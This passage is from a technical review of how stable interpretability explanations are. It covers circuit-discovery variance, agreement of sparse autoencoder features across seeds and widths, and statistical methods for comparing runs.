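Size can even reverse a comparison with chance. Over all sizes together, Mahale's circuits led to conflicting statements slightly more often than random circuits of matching sizes did (0.73 against 0.68), as if circuit discovery were worse than guessing. The reason is that a random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches every attention head and MLP in the model, so all such circuits lead to the same statement. Nearly half of the specifications that yielded a circuit gave one at least that large. To remove the effect, Mahale compares only circuits of equal size. If $F_g$ is the flip rate among specifications whose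 circuits have size $g$, and $w_g$ is the number of pairs those specifications form, the size-matched flip rate is a weighted average:

$$F_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_g w_g F_g}{\sum_g w_g}$$

On this measure the discovered circuits flip less often than random ones, at 0.27 against 0.42.

Matching on size can hide real differences, however, because size often depends on the settings under study. If one substitute value leads to a circuit of 10 edges and another to a circuit of 1,000, that difference is itself a failure to persist, but a comparison at fixed size does not show it. Mahale reports the flip rate with and without matching, which shows how much of the disagreement comes from size. For SAEs, the equivalent is to report the number of live features in each dictionary and give matches as a share of each number.

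## Repeated runs with the settings held fixed

Any study that varies a setting first needs to measure how much its explanations differ when only chance varies. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.561 between circuits whose pipelines differed only in the sample of prompts. Suppose an analyst changes one setting of a circuit-discovery pipeline, and the new circuit has an overlap of 0.56 with the old one. If the analyst then restores the original setting, reruns the pipeline on a different sample of prompts, and gets an overlap of 0.56 again, the first result is no evidence that the setting matters.

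### What a rerun can redraw

Chance enters a pipeline at several points, and each supports a different kind of claim.

| What the rerun redraws | What the resulting spread measures |
|---|---|
| Initial weights of the SAE | Dependence of the features on where training started |
| Order of the SAE's training data | Dependence on the sequence of examples |
| Prompts | Dependence on the sample that stands in for the task |
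| Training of the studied model | Whether the finding holds for other models trained the same way |

Researchers need to retrain a model to support a claim about how networks in general solve a task, but not to explain one released model. Retraining a large language model is too expensive for most researchers, so evidence on the last row comes mainly from small networks.

*PhysSAE* varies the seeds of both the studied network and the SAE. For each of six physics equations, it trains three networks and then three SAEs on each network, for 54 SAEs in total. The mean similarity between SAE seeds is about 0.35, barely above the 0.31 or so that the formula for random dictionaries gives for 512 features in 128 dimensions. Only 1–2% of features exceed 0.7.

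The paper contrasts this with the effect of removing a feature, which it measures as the smallest part of the equation's domain that contains 80% of the change in the network's output. It reports a standard deviation for this measure across network seeds of below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33. Those probably include differences between physical concepts as well as between seeds, but the claim is hard to check without a value for each seed. The paper also measures the effect with only the first of each network's three SAEs, so causal localisation might still depend on the SAE.

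Nested designs like this one also have fewer independent runs than they seem to. If $\sigma_{\text{net}}^2$ is the variance between networks and $\sigma_{\text{SAE}}^2$ the variance between SAEs on the same network, the average over three networks with three SAEs each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{net}}^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{SAE}}^2}{9}$$

Training more SAEs on each network reduces only the second term.

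### SAEs that start from different weights

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the factor in the first row of the table by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They counted shared features as Jedryszek and Crook did, by double matching on encoder and decoder directions. Two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

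That comparison changes the model and the width together. But when Paulo and Belrose changed only the width on Pythia-160M, the narrower SAEs again had more features in common. The similarity threshold does not explain the disagreement either. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the organisation where both of them work, describes a looser count that accepts any pair on which the two matchings agree, however dissimilar. More than 30% of features still had no counterpart at a width of 131,000. (The post gives 53% instead of 42% for the narrower SAEs under the strict rule. The conference paper is the later source.)

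Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have been absent from all eight. So the 42% average combines features that recur in most runs with features that almost never recur.

Some features that fail to recur are still meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 for predicting when the feature fires, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An analyst who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that this feature existed.

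### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues estimate the chance of recurrence for each feature separately. They train $N+1$ SAEs, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the others contain a feature similar to feature $a_i$ of the anchor:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $b_j^{(k)}$ is feature $j$ of the $k$-th other SAE, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition holds. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and a TopK sparsity of 64, each trained on a billion tokens of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. All 96 received the same activations in the same order, so the seeds varied only the initial weights. Shuffling the data as well might have lowered the probabilities, but this experiment did not test that.

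The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. This is much higher than the 42% on Pythia-160M, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, a narrower dictionary and a looser matching rule that considers only decoder directions.

They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In the main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. They describe the distribution as two separate groups with relatively few features between them, but 38% of features fall between the two cut-offs.

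Averaging over the features of one run also overstates the reproducibility of the full set of features that training could produce. If 1,000 possible features each appear in 90% of runs and another 1,000 each appear in 10%, a typical run contains 900 of the first kind and 100 of the second. The mean reappearance probability of its features is then 0.82, compared with 0.50 for all 2,000 possible features. A dictionary can therefore have a high average and still miss many possible features.

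Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for several types of SAE, all with 16,384 features on the same layer:

| SAE type | Features active per input | Unstable share | Stable share | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.6% | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 5.3% | 61.9% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 48 | 8.0% | 56.0% | 88.2% |
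| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52.2% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 11.8% | 49.9% | 90.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 9.7% | 52.3% | 89.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 2.8% | 71.6% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 4.9% | 62.4% | 84.1% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 88.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 3.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token, and this made almost no difference. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several values of $k$ at once, and this extra constraint seems to make the dictionary depend less on the seed.

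For TopK, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction but more than doubled the share of unstable features. The ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed activations less well. The tradeoff between reconstruction and stability was not fixed, however, because JumpReLU with 93 active features explained the same variance as TopK with 80, and its unstable share was about a third as large.

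Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs, which they trained with an L1 penalty, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, and that a larger $k$ lowered the agreement. The L1 penalty does not guarantee stability, however, since the SAEs in *PhysSAE* also used it and were still unstable. They used between 77 and 141 active features to describe a vector with only 128 entries, so the penalty probably did little to narrow the choice of dictionary.

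### What the unstable features contribute

Analysts could discard unstable features if those features had no function. To test whether they have one, Gerasimov and colleagues set either $N$ randomly chosen stable features or $4N$ unstable ones to zero and measured the damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. They repeated each random draw ten times. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so removing four times as many unstable features more than compensates for their lower frequency. Removing the stable features did far more damage on both measures.

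Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones. GPT-5, given only the descriptions, correctly classified 88% of a balanced test set as stable or unstable.

The masking test treats unstable features as a group, so it can't rule out that a particular one matters for some rare input, which is often the kind of input a safety analyst looks for. Another experiment suggests that unstable features do help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the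 training also moved some features towards directions that reappear less often, presumably because those directions reduced the error.

They explain this by proposing that unstable features occupy a reproducible region, which each seed divides differently. Such regions would overlap by about 60% by chance, so a second test is more informative than the raw overlap. They trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE and applied it to another. It did almost as well on the second SAE as on the first, with an F1 score of about 0.7. F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that are right with the share of unstable features it finds. Labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2.

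Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to show how this could happen. They generated the data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE learned a different set of directions for the plane. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

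They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of similarity thresholds, so the SAE training procedure alone cannot explain the stable features in the trained model. Features from the random model could still get high scores for their automatic descriptions, so on this test repeating the run revealed a problem that would have been missed by looking only at those scores.

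### Circuits from resampled prompts

Attribution-based circuit discovery has no initial weights to vary, so its run-to-run spread comes from the prompts. Méloux and colleagues estimated that spread with the bootstrap, which forms a new dataset by drawing prompts from the original with replacement. When the new dataset is the same size as the original, some prompts appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Méloux and colleagues built 100 such datasets, ran the complete pipeline on each and compared every pair of resulting circuits.

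The mean overlap of 0.561 covers three tasks and three models. Averages for individual model–task combinations ranged from 0.33, for the Greater-Than task on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to 1.00, for subject–verb agreement on GPT-2 small, where every resample gave the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight combinations they list meets this standard.

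Mean overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The paraphrase average omits subject–verb agreement, the most stable task under the bootstrap. For the five combinations tested all three ways, mean overlap was about 0.43 under the bootstrap, 0.75 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrases.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism may be more robust to changes of wording than the choice of edges is to sampling noise. This is strange, because new datasets should vary at least as much as resamples of an old one. For indirect object identification on Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from bootstrap resamples disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while circuits from new datasets disagreed on 15%. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a gap. The two sets of prompts may also have differed in size or source, in which case the comparison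 does not isolate the effect of resampling.

Part of the instability comes from variation in the scores of individual edges. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half its mean. With the faster linear estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. An edge well above the cut-off will then stay in the circuit, but two edges near the cut-off can easily swap places if their true scores differ by less than 3%. Swaps matter more in small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 0.71.

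Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that a better scoring rule can reduce this spread. The common method moves the input in $K$ steps from the corrupted to the clean prompt, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step. If $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric there, the two scores are

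$$(a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Suppose there are two steps, the activation goes from 0 to 0.9 to 1.0, and the gradient is 1 at the start of the first step and 0 at the start of the second. The common method gives a score of 0.5 and CEAP gives 0.9. CEAP's score is more sensible, because most of the activation's change happened while it was affecting the output.

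Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from the common method. This supports the view that part of the spread comes from the estimator, though the size of the improvement is quite uncertain with four samples per condition.

They also found that a model can use different circuits for different templates, the sentence frames into which a dataset inserts names or nouns. When they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why rephrasing changes a circuit. This can be consistent with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases because Méloux and colleagues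 compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can conceal differences between prompts.

Mixing templates probably explains little of the bootstrap spread directly, because resampling barely changes the mix. In a dataset of 1,000 prompts split evenly between two templates, each template's share typically changes by only 1.6 percentage points. Mixing could still contribute indirectly if combining the two templates' scores leaves more edges close to the cut-off. Running the bootstrap separately for each template would test this.

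### Sampling noise and non-identifiability

More prompts reduce sampling noise, but even unlimited data would not single out one circuit if several explain the model equally well. Méloux and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability, following a 2025 paper they wrote with Maniu. For example, two edges might carry the same information to the output, so that the model needs only one of them. A circuit with either edge would then pass the usual tests.

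An analyst can test for the difference by increasing the number of prompts. If the overlap between circuits from separate samples rises towards 1, the earlier disagreement was sampling noise. If it levels off below 1, the disagreement has another cause, possibly non-identifiability or a flaw in the search. Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it.

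Getting the same circuit in every run also does not show that it is the only one. Attribution is deterministic once the prompts and settings are fixed, so with enough prompts it will usually return the same circuit every time, even if a quite different circuit would pass every test. The perfect bootstrap score for subject–verb agreement on GPT-2 small therefore shows only that the pipeline is consistent on that task. To find alternatives, the analyst has to search for them deliberately or change the settings.

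Every run in the two language-model studies received identical data, so sampling noise cannot explain the disagreement between SAEs in either study. Either training stopped short of the best dictionary or several dictionaries are about equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the first possibility by varying training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off near 8%, although the stable share kept rising slowly. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the SAE's loss where training can settle. Local minima need not be equally good, so each run's final loss is worth reporting alongside the overlap.

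### How many seeds are enough

The answer depends on whether the claim concerns a single feature or an average. Take a feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.75. The chance that it appears in all of three further runs is $0.75^3$, or 42%, so a study with four seeds would often describe it as perfectly reproducible. The standard error of its estimated probability is

$$\text{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

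which is 0.25 for three comparisons and 0.04 for the 95 comparisons available to Gerasimov and colleagues.

A feature that has appeared in all $N$ further runs could, at 95% confidence, have a true probability of appearing in a run as low as $0.05^{1/N}$. This bound is 0.37 for three runs and 0.97 for 95 runs. Showing that a particular feature has a probability of at least 0.95 takes 59 further runs without a miss.

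Few researchers can afford to train a large SAE with many seeds, and most don't need to. The average over a dictionary is much more precise than the estimate for one feature, so a handful of seeds may be enough to show that one type of SAE is more reproducible than another. But features from the same run are not independent observations, because an unlucky initialisation can affect many of them at once. Only more runs can average out that effect.

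Pairwise comparisons exaggerate the amount of evidence in a similar way. Five seeds give ten pairs but only five independent runs. Suppose four runs overlap with one another at 0.8, and the fifth overlaps with each of them at 0.4. Six pairs then score 0.8 and four score 0.4, for a mean of 0.64. Treating the ten pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.07, even though all four low scores involve the same run.

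The jackknife avoids this by leaving out one *run* at a time. If $m_{-i}$ is the mean overlap without run $i$, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of these means over the $n$ runs, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(m_{-i}-\bar{m}\right)^2}$$

The mean overlap is 0.8 without the fifth run and 0.6 without any one of the others. These values give a standard error of 0.16, more than twice the first estimate. The analyst could instead bootstrap over runs, but this sometimes draws the same run twice, and the analyst then has to exclude that run's overlap of 1 with itself.

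The same caution applies to published spreads. Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs form 36 pairs, Wu and colleagues' four samples form six, and Méloux and colleagues' 100 bootstrap datasets form 4,950.

### Using the same seeds for two settings

To compare two settings, an analyst can run both with the same list of seeds and take the difference within each seed. This is called pairing. If the scores under settings $A$ and $B$ have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across seeds and a correlation of $\rho$, then

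$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Suppose the results at each of two settings have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. With unrelated seeds, the difference between the settings has a standard deviation of 0.07. With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.8, that falls to 0.03, so the analyst needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision. The same approach works for prompts if the analyst uses the same bootstrap datasets for both settings.

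Pairing runs by seed is safe for comparing scores if the analyst uses several seeds, but it is misleading when the response is the overlap between the two runs' explanations. Two SAEs that start from the same weights may end with similar features partly because of that shared start. An analyst who compares only such pairs will overestimate how much the features stay the same when a setting changes.

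This problem may have occurred with Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Balagansky and colleagues matched its features between adjacent layers and reported good agreement. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had used the same initialisation seed, and they think the good agreement probably depended on this. Nobody can check this from the released SAEs alone, because the collection contains no second seed. A study that trains its own SAEs can report the overlap between settings both with shared seeds and with different ones.

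Changing the width complicates pairing further. A wider SAE has larger weight matrices, so the same seed may not give it the same starting directions as a narrower one. To pair runs across widths, an analyst has to copy the narrow SAE's initial directions into the wide one.

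## One-factor sweeps of width and sparsity

An analyst who knows how much explanations vary between identical runs can change one setting to see whether it adds to the variation. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) did this for image heatmaps in *SAM* and ran into several problems that also affect SAE sweeps.

### Superpixels and seeds

Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to withstand small changes to the pixels. For each heatmap method, the researchers changed one setting at a time and kept the others at their defaults.

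One of the methods was LIME, which divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It greys out random sets of superpixels and uses the classifier's scores to estimate how much each superpixel matters. The user chooses the number of superpixels, and the seed determines which sets LIME greys out.

Bansal and colleagues scored heatmaps with several tests. One of them, Insertion, adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance and records how fast the classifier's confidence rises. The standard deviation of LIME's Insertion score was 130.5 times higher when they varied the number of superpixels than when they varied the seed.

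That ratio applies to averages over the whole dataset. For each seed, they averaged the score over all 1,735 images before calculating the standard deviation across seeds. If the seed's effect is independent from one image to the next, averaging shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}$, or about 42. Changing the number of superpixels shifts the scores of many images in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove that effect. For a single image, the ratio could be as low as 130.5/42, or about 3.

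The heatmaps themselves also changed noticeably with the seed. For ResNet-50, heatmaps from different seeds had an average structural similarity of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The seed therefore matters when a doctor reads a single heatmap, though it hardly affects a researcher's comparison of methods by their average scores.

Few researchers have proposed ways to measure this kind of sensitivity. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduced automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups. "Hyperparameter sensitivity" is one of only two groups that mainly test whether explanations are consistent. It includes tests from six publications, compared with 119 for tests against datasets with known or human-annotated answers. The reviewers found it used for heatmaps and similar methods. They think it could also work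 for concept-based explanations, the category closest to SAE features, but found no published example.

### Six SAE settings on ResNet-50

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) ran similar sweeps for SAEs on ResNet-50. Their SAEs decompose contributions instead of activations. A contribution estimates how much one channel of a layer raised the network's score for its top prediction on a particular image. They call each SAE feature a mode, which is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.

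In the baseline, the dictionary has three modes per channel, and a mode counts as active only if its value reaches a threshold of 0.9. Melander and colleagues varied six settings on four of the network's layers:

| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Strength of the L1 penalty | 0, 0.0001, 0.01 |
| Activation threshold | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Modes per channel | 1, 3, 5 |
| Seed | three seeds |
| Size of the encoder's hidden layer | 128, 512, 2,048, 4,096 |
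| Sign of the dictionary's entries | non-negative, unrestricted |

They call the results robust as long as the settings are not extreme. Reconstruction got worse only when the threshold was too high, the dictionary had no more modes than the layer had channels, or the encoder was too small. Removing a mode's channels harmed recognition of its class more than recognition of other classes, and this effect was similar across the levels they tested.

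We can learn little about sparsity from the L1 result, because the baseline applies this penalty to the entries of the dictionary. In a standard ReLU SAE, the L1 penalty applies to the activations and so influences L0. Here the threshold influences L0 instead, and the results of varying it are less reassuring. Melander and colleagues use a baseline threshold of 0.9, which they describe as too high for good reconstruction. Lowering it changed the modes moderately, especially in the middle layers.

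The evidence on the threshold is also hard to interpret. According to the caption of the reconstruction plot, each value is an average over all configurations of the other settings. If the runs came from one-factor sweeps, the average for the baseline threshold would include the runs with the smallest dictionary and encoder, but the averages for the other thresholds would not. The baseline could then look worse even if the threshold had no effect. A full grid would avoid this imbalance, but elsewhere Melander and colleagues describe sweeps that hold the other settings constant.

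Their measure of similarity to the baseline also hides changes to individual modes. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they added up all modes whose correlation with the class exceeded 0.2 (or took the best mode if none did) and compared the totals. If a mode splits into two perpendicular parts of equal length, each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the original, but their sum is identical to it. For the class "black widow", different settings gave different numbers of modes with very similar sums. The robustness claim therefore applies to the combined pattern for a class, and an analyst who wants to interpret a single mode needs a separate test.

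### Features that survive a wider dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested features one by one. They trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

They compared each narrow SAE separately with every wider one, pairing directions one to one so that as many pairs as possible had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A direction is persistent if it is paired at this threshold in every comparison. At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of directions were persistent for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron model. Random directions cannot explain this, because in the 3,072 dimensions of the Gemini vectors, the best match among 131,072 of them would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

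When Peng and colleagues instead matched features by the correlation between their activations, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist.

These results suggest that most of a narrow SAE's features survive when the dictionary is widened. But the roughly 2,970 persistent Gemini directions make up only 2.3% of the widest dictionary, so an analyst using only the narrow SAE would miss most of what the wide one contains.

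The main results lack a comparison with a second SAE of width 4,096 trained from another seed. If that SAE also shared only about 73% of its features with the first, the losses between widths might have nothing to do with width. The criterion is also strict, because a direction counts as lost if it fails in any one of the five comparisons.

Peng and colleagues have a theory that predicts persistence. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed but unknown list of $M$ "atomic" features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. An SAE of width $m$ whose loss is close to the best possible must then recover feature $i$ if

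$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the width. The sum is the total frequency of all features too rare to be among the top $m$. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so a feature that meets the condition at one width also meets it at every larger width. Rare features have no such guarantee, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that features that fail to recur across seeds fire less often.

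The guarantee is weak in practice. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the width. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 multiplies the width by 32 but the guaranteed features by less than 6. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem promises. Because $C$ is unknown, the theorem also can't predict a figure such as 72.6%. (Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, reviewed the proofs and provide versions checked in the proof assistant Lean.)

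The theorem also assumes that the SAE has the right sparsity level and that this level is the same at every width. In the main experiment, however, Peng and colleagues increased $k$ with width, using 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for widths up to 32,768, and 128 for the two widest SAEs. Persistence from width 4,096 upwards therefore reflects changes in both width and sparsity.

They report that their results also hold with $k$ fixed at 128, which is a cleaner test of width. The persistent share could still be lower in that test, because the narrow SAEs then have four times as many active features, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that a larger $k$ reduced agreement between seeds.

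### Splitting and absorption

Even when a direction persists, the feature may fire on different inputs. Peng and colleagues followed the feature for texts that begin with the letter "a" and measured how often it fired on four two-letter beginnings:

| Width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

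At a width of 2,048, three narrower features had mostly replaced the general feature. One fired on 87% of "ab" texts, another on 89% of "ap" texts and a third on 78% of "as" texts. This is feature splitting, in which several specific features replace a general one as the dictionary grows.

In a related effect called absorption, the general feature stays in the dictionary but doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover, because a specific feature already includes its direction. Chanin and colleagues, whose work Peng and colleagues build on, studied both effects in *A is for absorption*. The general feature at width 2,048 appears to show absorption.

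Absorption happens because it makes the explanation sparser without reducing accuracy. Let the perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$ be the directions for "begins with a" and "begins with ab". A text that begins with "ab" contributes $p + c$ to the activation. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two active features to reconstruct this, while an SAE that has learned the combined direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only one, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. Both reconstruct the text perfectly, but the second has an L0 of 1 instead of 2 and an L1 norm of 1.41 instead of 2. Every text that begins with "ab" also begins with "a", so the SAE can leave the general feature off for these texts and still reconstruct them accurately.

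Matching by direction can miss this. The combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both $p$ and $c$, so at a threshold of 0.7 it would match either of them. At width 2,048, the general feature still points almost the same way as its counterpart in the widest SAE, with a coefficient of 0.92 on that direction, so it would count as persistent even though it misses three quarters of "ab" texts. This may partly explain why fewer Gemini features persist when Peng and colleagues compare activations.

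Width determines which of these solutions an SAE can learn. Suppose a family consists of a general feature, "pet", and two specific ones, "dog" and "cat". With one dictionary entry for the family, the SAE learns a blend that fires on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all three features separately. As the dictionary grows, the general feature therefore disappears and then returns, as in the table.

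But a small $k$ can produce the same result even when the dictionary has room for all three, because the combined features use fewer of the $k$ places. To separate the two explanations, Peng and colleagues raised $k$ in the narrower SAEs to the value used in the widest ones, and the dip in the "a" feature disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too small a $k$. An analyst who swept width only at a small $k$ would have attributed the splitting to width.

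According to Peng and colleagues, Chanin and colleagues showed that a badly chosen $k$ also makes the learned directions correlated, and suggested choosing $k$ to keep them close to perpendicular. Among the features Peng and colleagues selected for beginnings with "a", such as "ab" and "ap", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. But $k$ also doubled between those widths, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

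### Quantities that change along with width

Peng and colleagues changed $k$ deliberately. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, however, changing only the width can also change L0. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes feature activation, but the number of features that improve reconstruction enough to offset the penalty depends on which features the dictionary contains.

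For example, a dictionary with features for "red" and "car" uses both to describe a red car. A wider dictionary might add a feature for "red car" and use only that one, which lowers L0. Or it might add a feature for the make of the car, a detail the narrower dictionary did not represent, which raises L0. The analyst has to measure L0 at each width because they cannot tell from the coefficient alone which effect is stronger.

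The consequences for a sweep are easiest to see in a formula. Let $R$ be the response, $n$ the width and $L$ the achieved L0. For a small change in width at a fixed coefficient,

$$\frac{dR}{dn} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial n} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial L}\,\frac{dL}{dn}$$

The first term is the effect of width at constant L0, and the second is the effect of the resulting change in L0. They can have opposite signs. Suppose doubling the width would raise the share of persistent features by 2 percentage points at constant L0. If it also raises L0 by 10 and each extra active feature lowers the share by 0.3 points, the sweep will show a fall of 1 point.

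Width can also change the share of dead features. In a TopK SAE of width $n$, the average feature fires on a fraction $k/n$ of inputs. With $k$ = 32, this is 0.78% at a width of 4,096 and 0.024% at 131,072. A feature's weights normally receive a gradient only when it fires, so the average feature in the wider SAE gets 1/32 as many updates from the same data. More features may die, and those that survive may be further from their final directions. Liu found that similarity between seeds can keep rising long after reconstruction has levelled off, so a wide SAE might look unstable only because it was trained too briefly.

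Fixing $k$ is the simplest way to hold sparsity constant, but it works only for TopK and similar variants. The number of dead features and the amount of training per feature can still change. The fixed $k$ may also be too small at every width, in which case absorption would distort every dictionary in the sweep. Repeating the sweep at a second value of $k$ would help detect this.

For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the analyst can match L0 by adjusting $\lambda$ at each width, but finding the right values takes extra training runs. Interpolating between runs can avoid some of the extra training if the response is a number such as reconstruction error, but comparing features requires an SAE trained to the matched L0.

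Matching L0 across widths is better for isolating the effect of width, while fixing the sparsity coefficient is better for predicting what happens when a user changes only the width. If only one of the two sweeps is feasible, the analyst should report L0, the number of live features and the reconstruction error for every run, along with the nominal settings, so that readers can at least see whether sparsity changed with width. For ready-made SAEs, the analyst should measure L0 on the prompts under study, since it may differ from the supplier's figure.

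### Range, spacing and the baseline

Whether a one-factor sweep shows a large effect depends heavily on its levels. Bansal and colleagues showed this for heatmaps made by covering one patch of the image at a time. They swept the patch width over two ranges, with these results for ResNet-50:

| Patch widths in pixels | Similarity of heatmaps | Std. dev. of Insertion score | Std. dev. of localisation error |
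|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 53, 54 | 0.96 | 0.023 | 0.118 |
| 5, 17, 29, 41, 53 | 0.82 | 0.149 | 0.283 |

The heatmaps look robust to patch width in the first sweep and sensitive to it in the second. Both results are correct, but only the wider sweep covers the range practitioners use. Patches much smaller than the object tend to give blank heatmaps, because covering a small part of the object barely affects the score.

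The localisation error, which measures how badly the heatmap locates the main object, behaves differently. The wide sweep covers 24 times the range of the narrow one, but the error's standard deviation is only 2.4 times as large. Changing the patch by a single pixel can shift the error considerably. An analyst who sweeps in steps of 12 pixels could easily mistake such a jump for a trend.

Spacing matters even more when the response falls and then recovers. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, the "a" feature fired on 96% of "ab" texts at a width of 512 and on 95% at 131,072. Comparing only those two widths would have suggested no effect, while comparing 512 with 2,048 would have shown a drop from 96% to 24%. Doubling the width at each step, as Peng and colleagues did, is a sensible default because it covers narrow and wide dictionaries equally.

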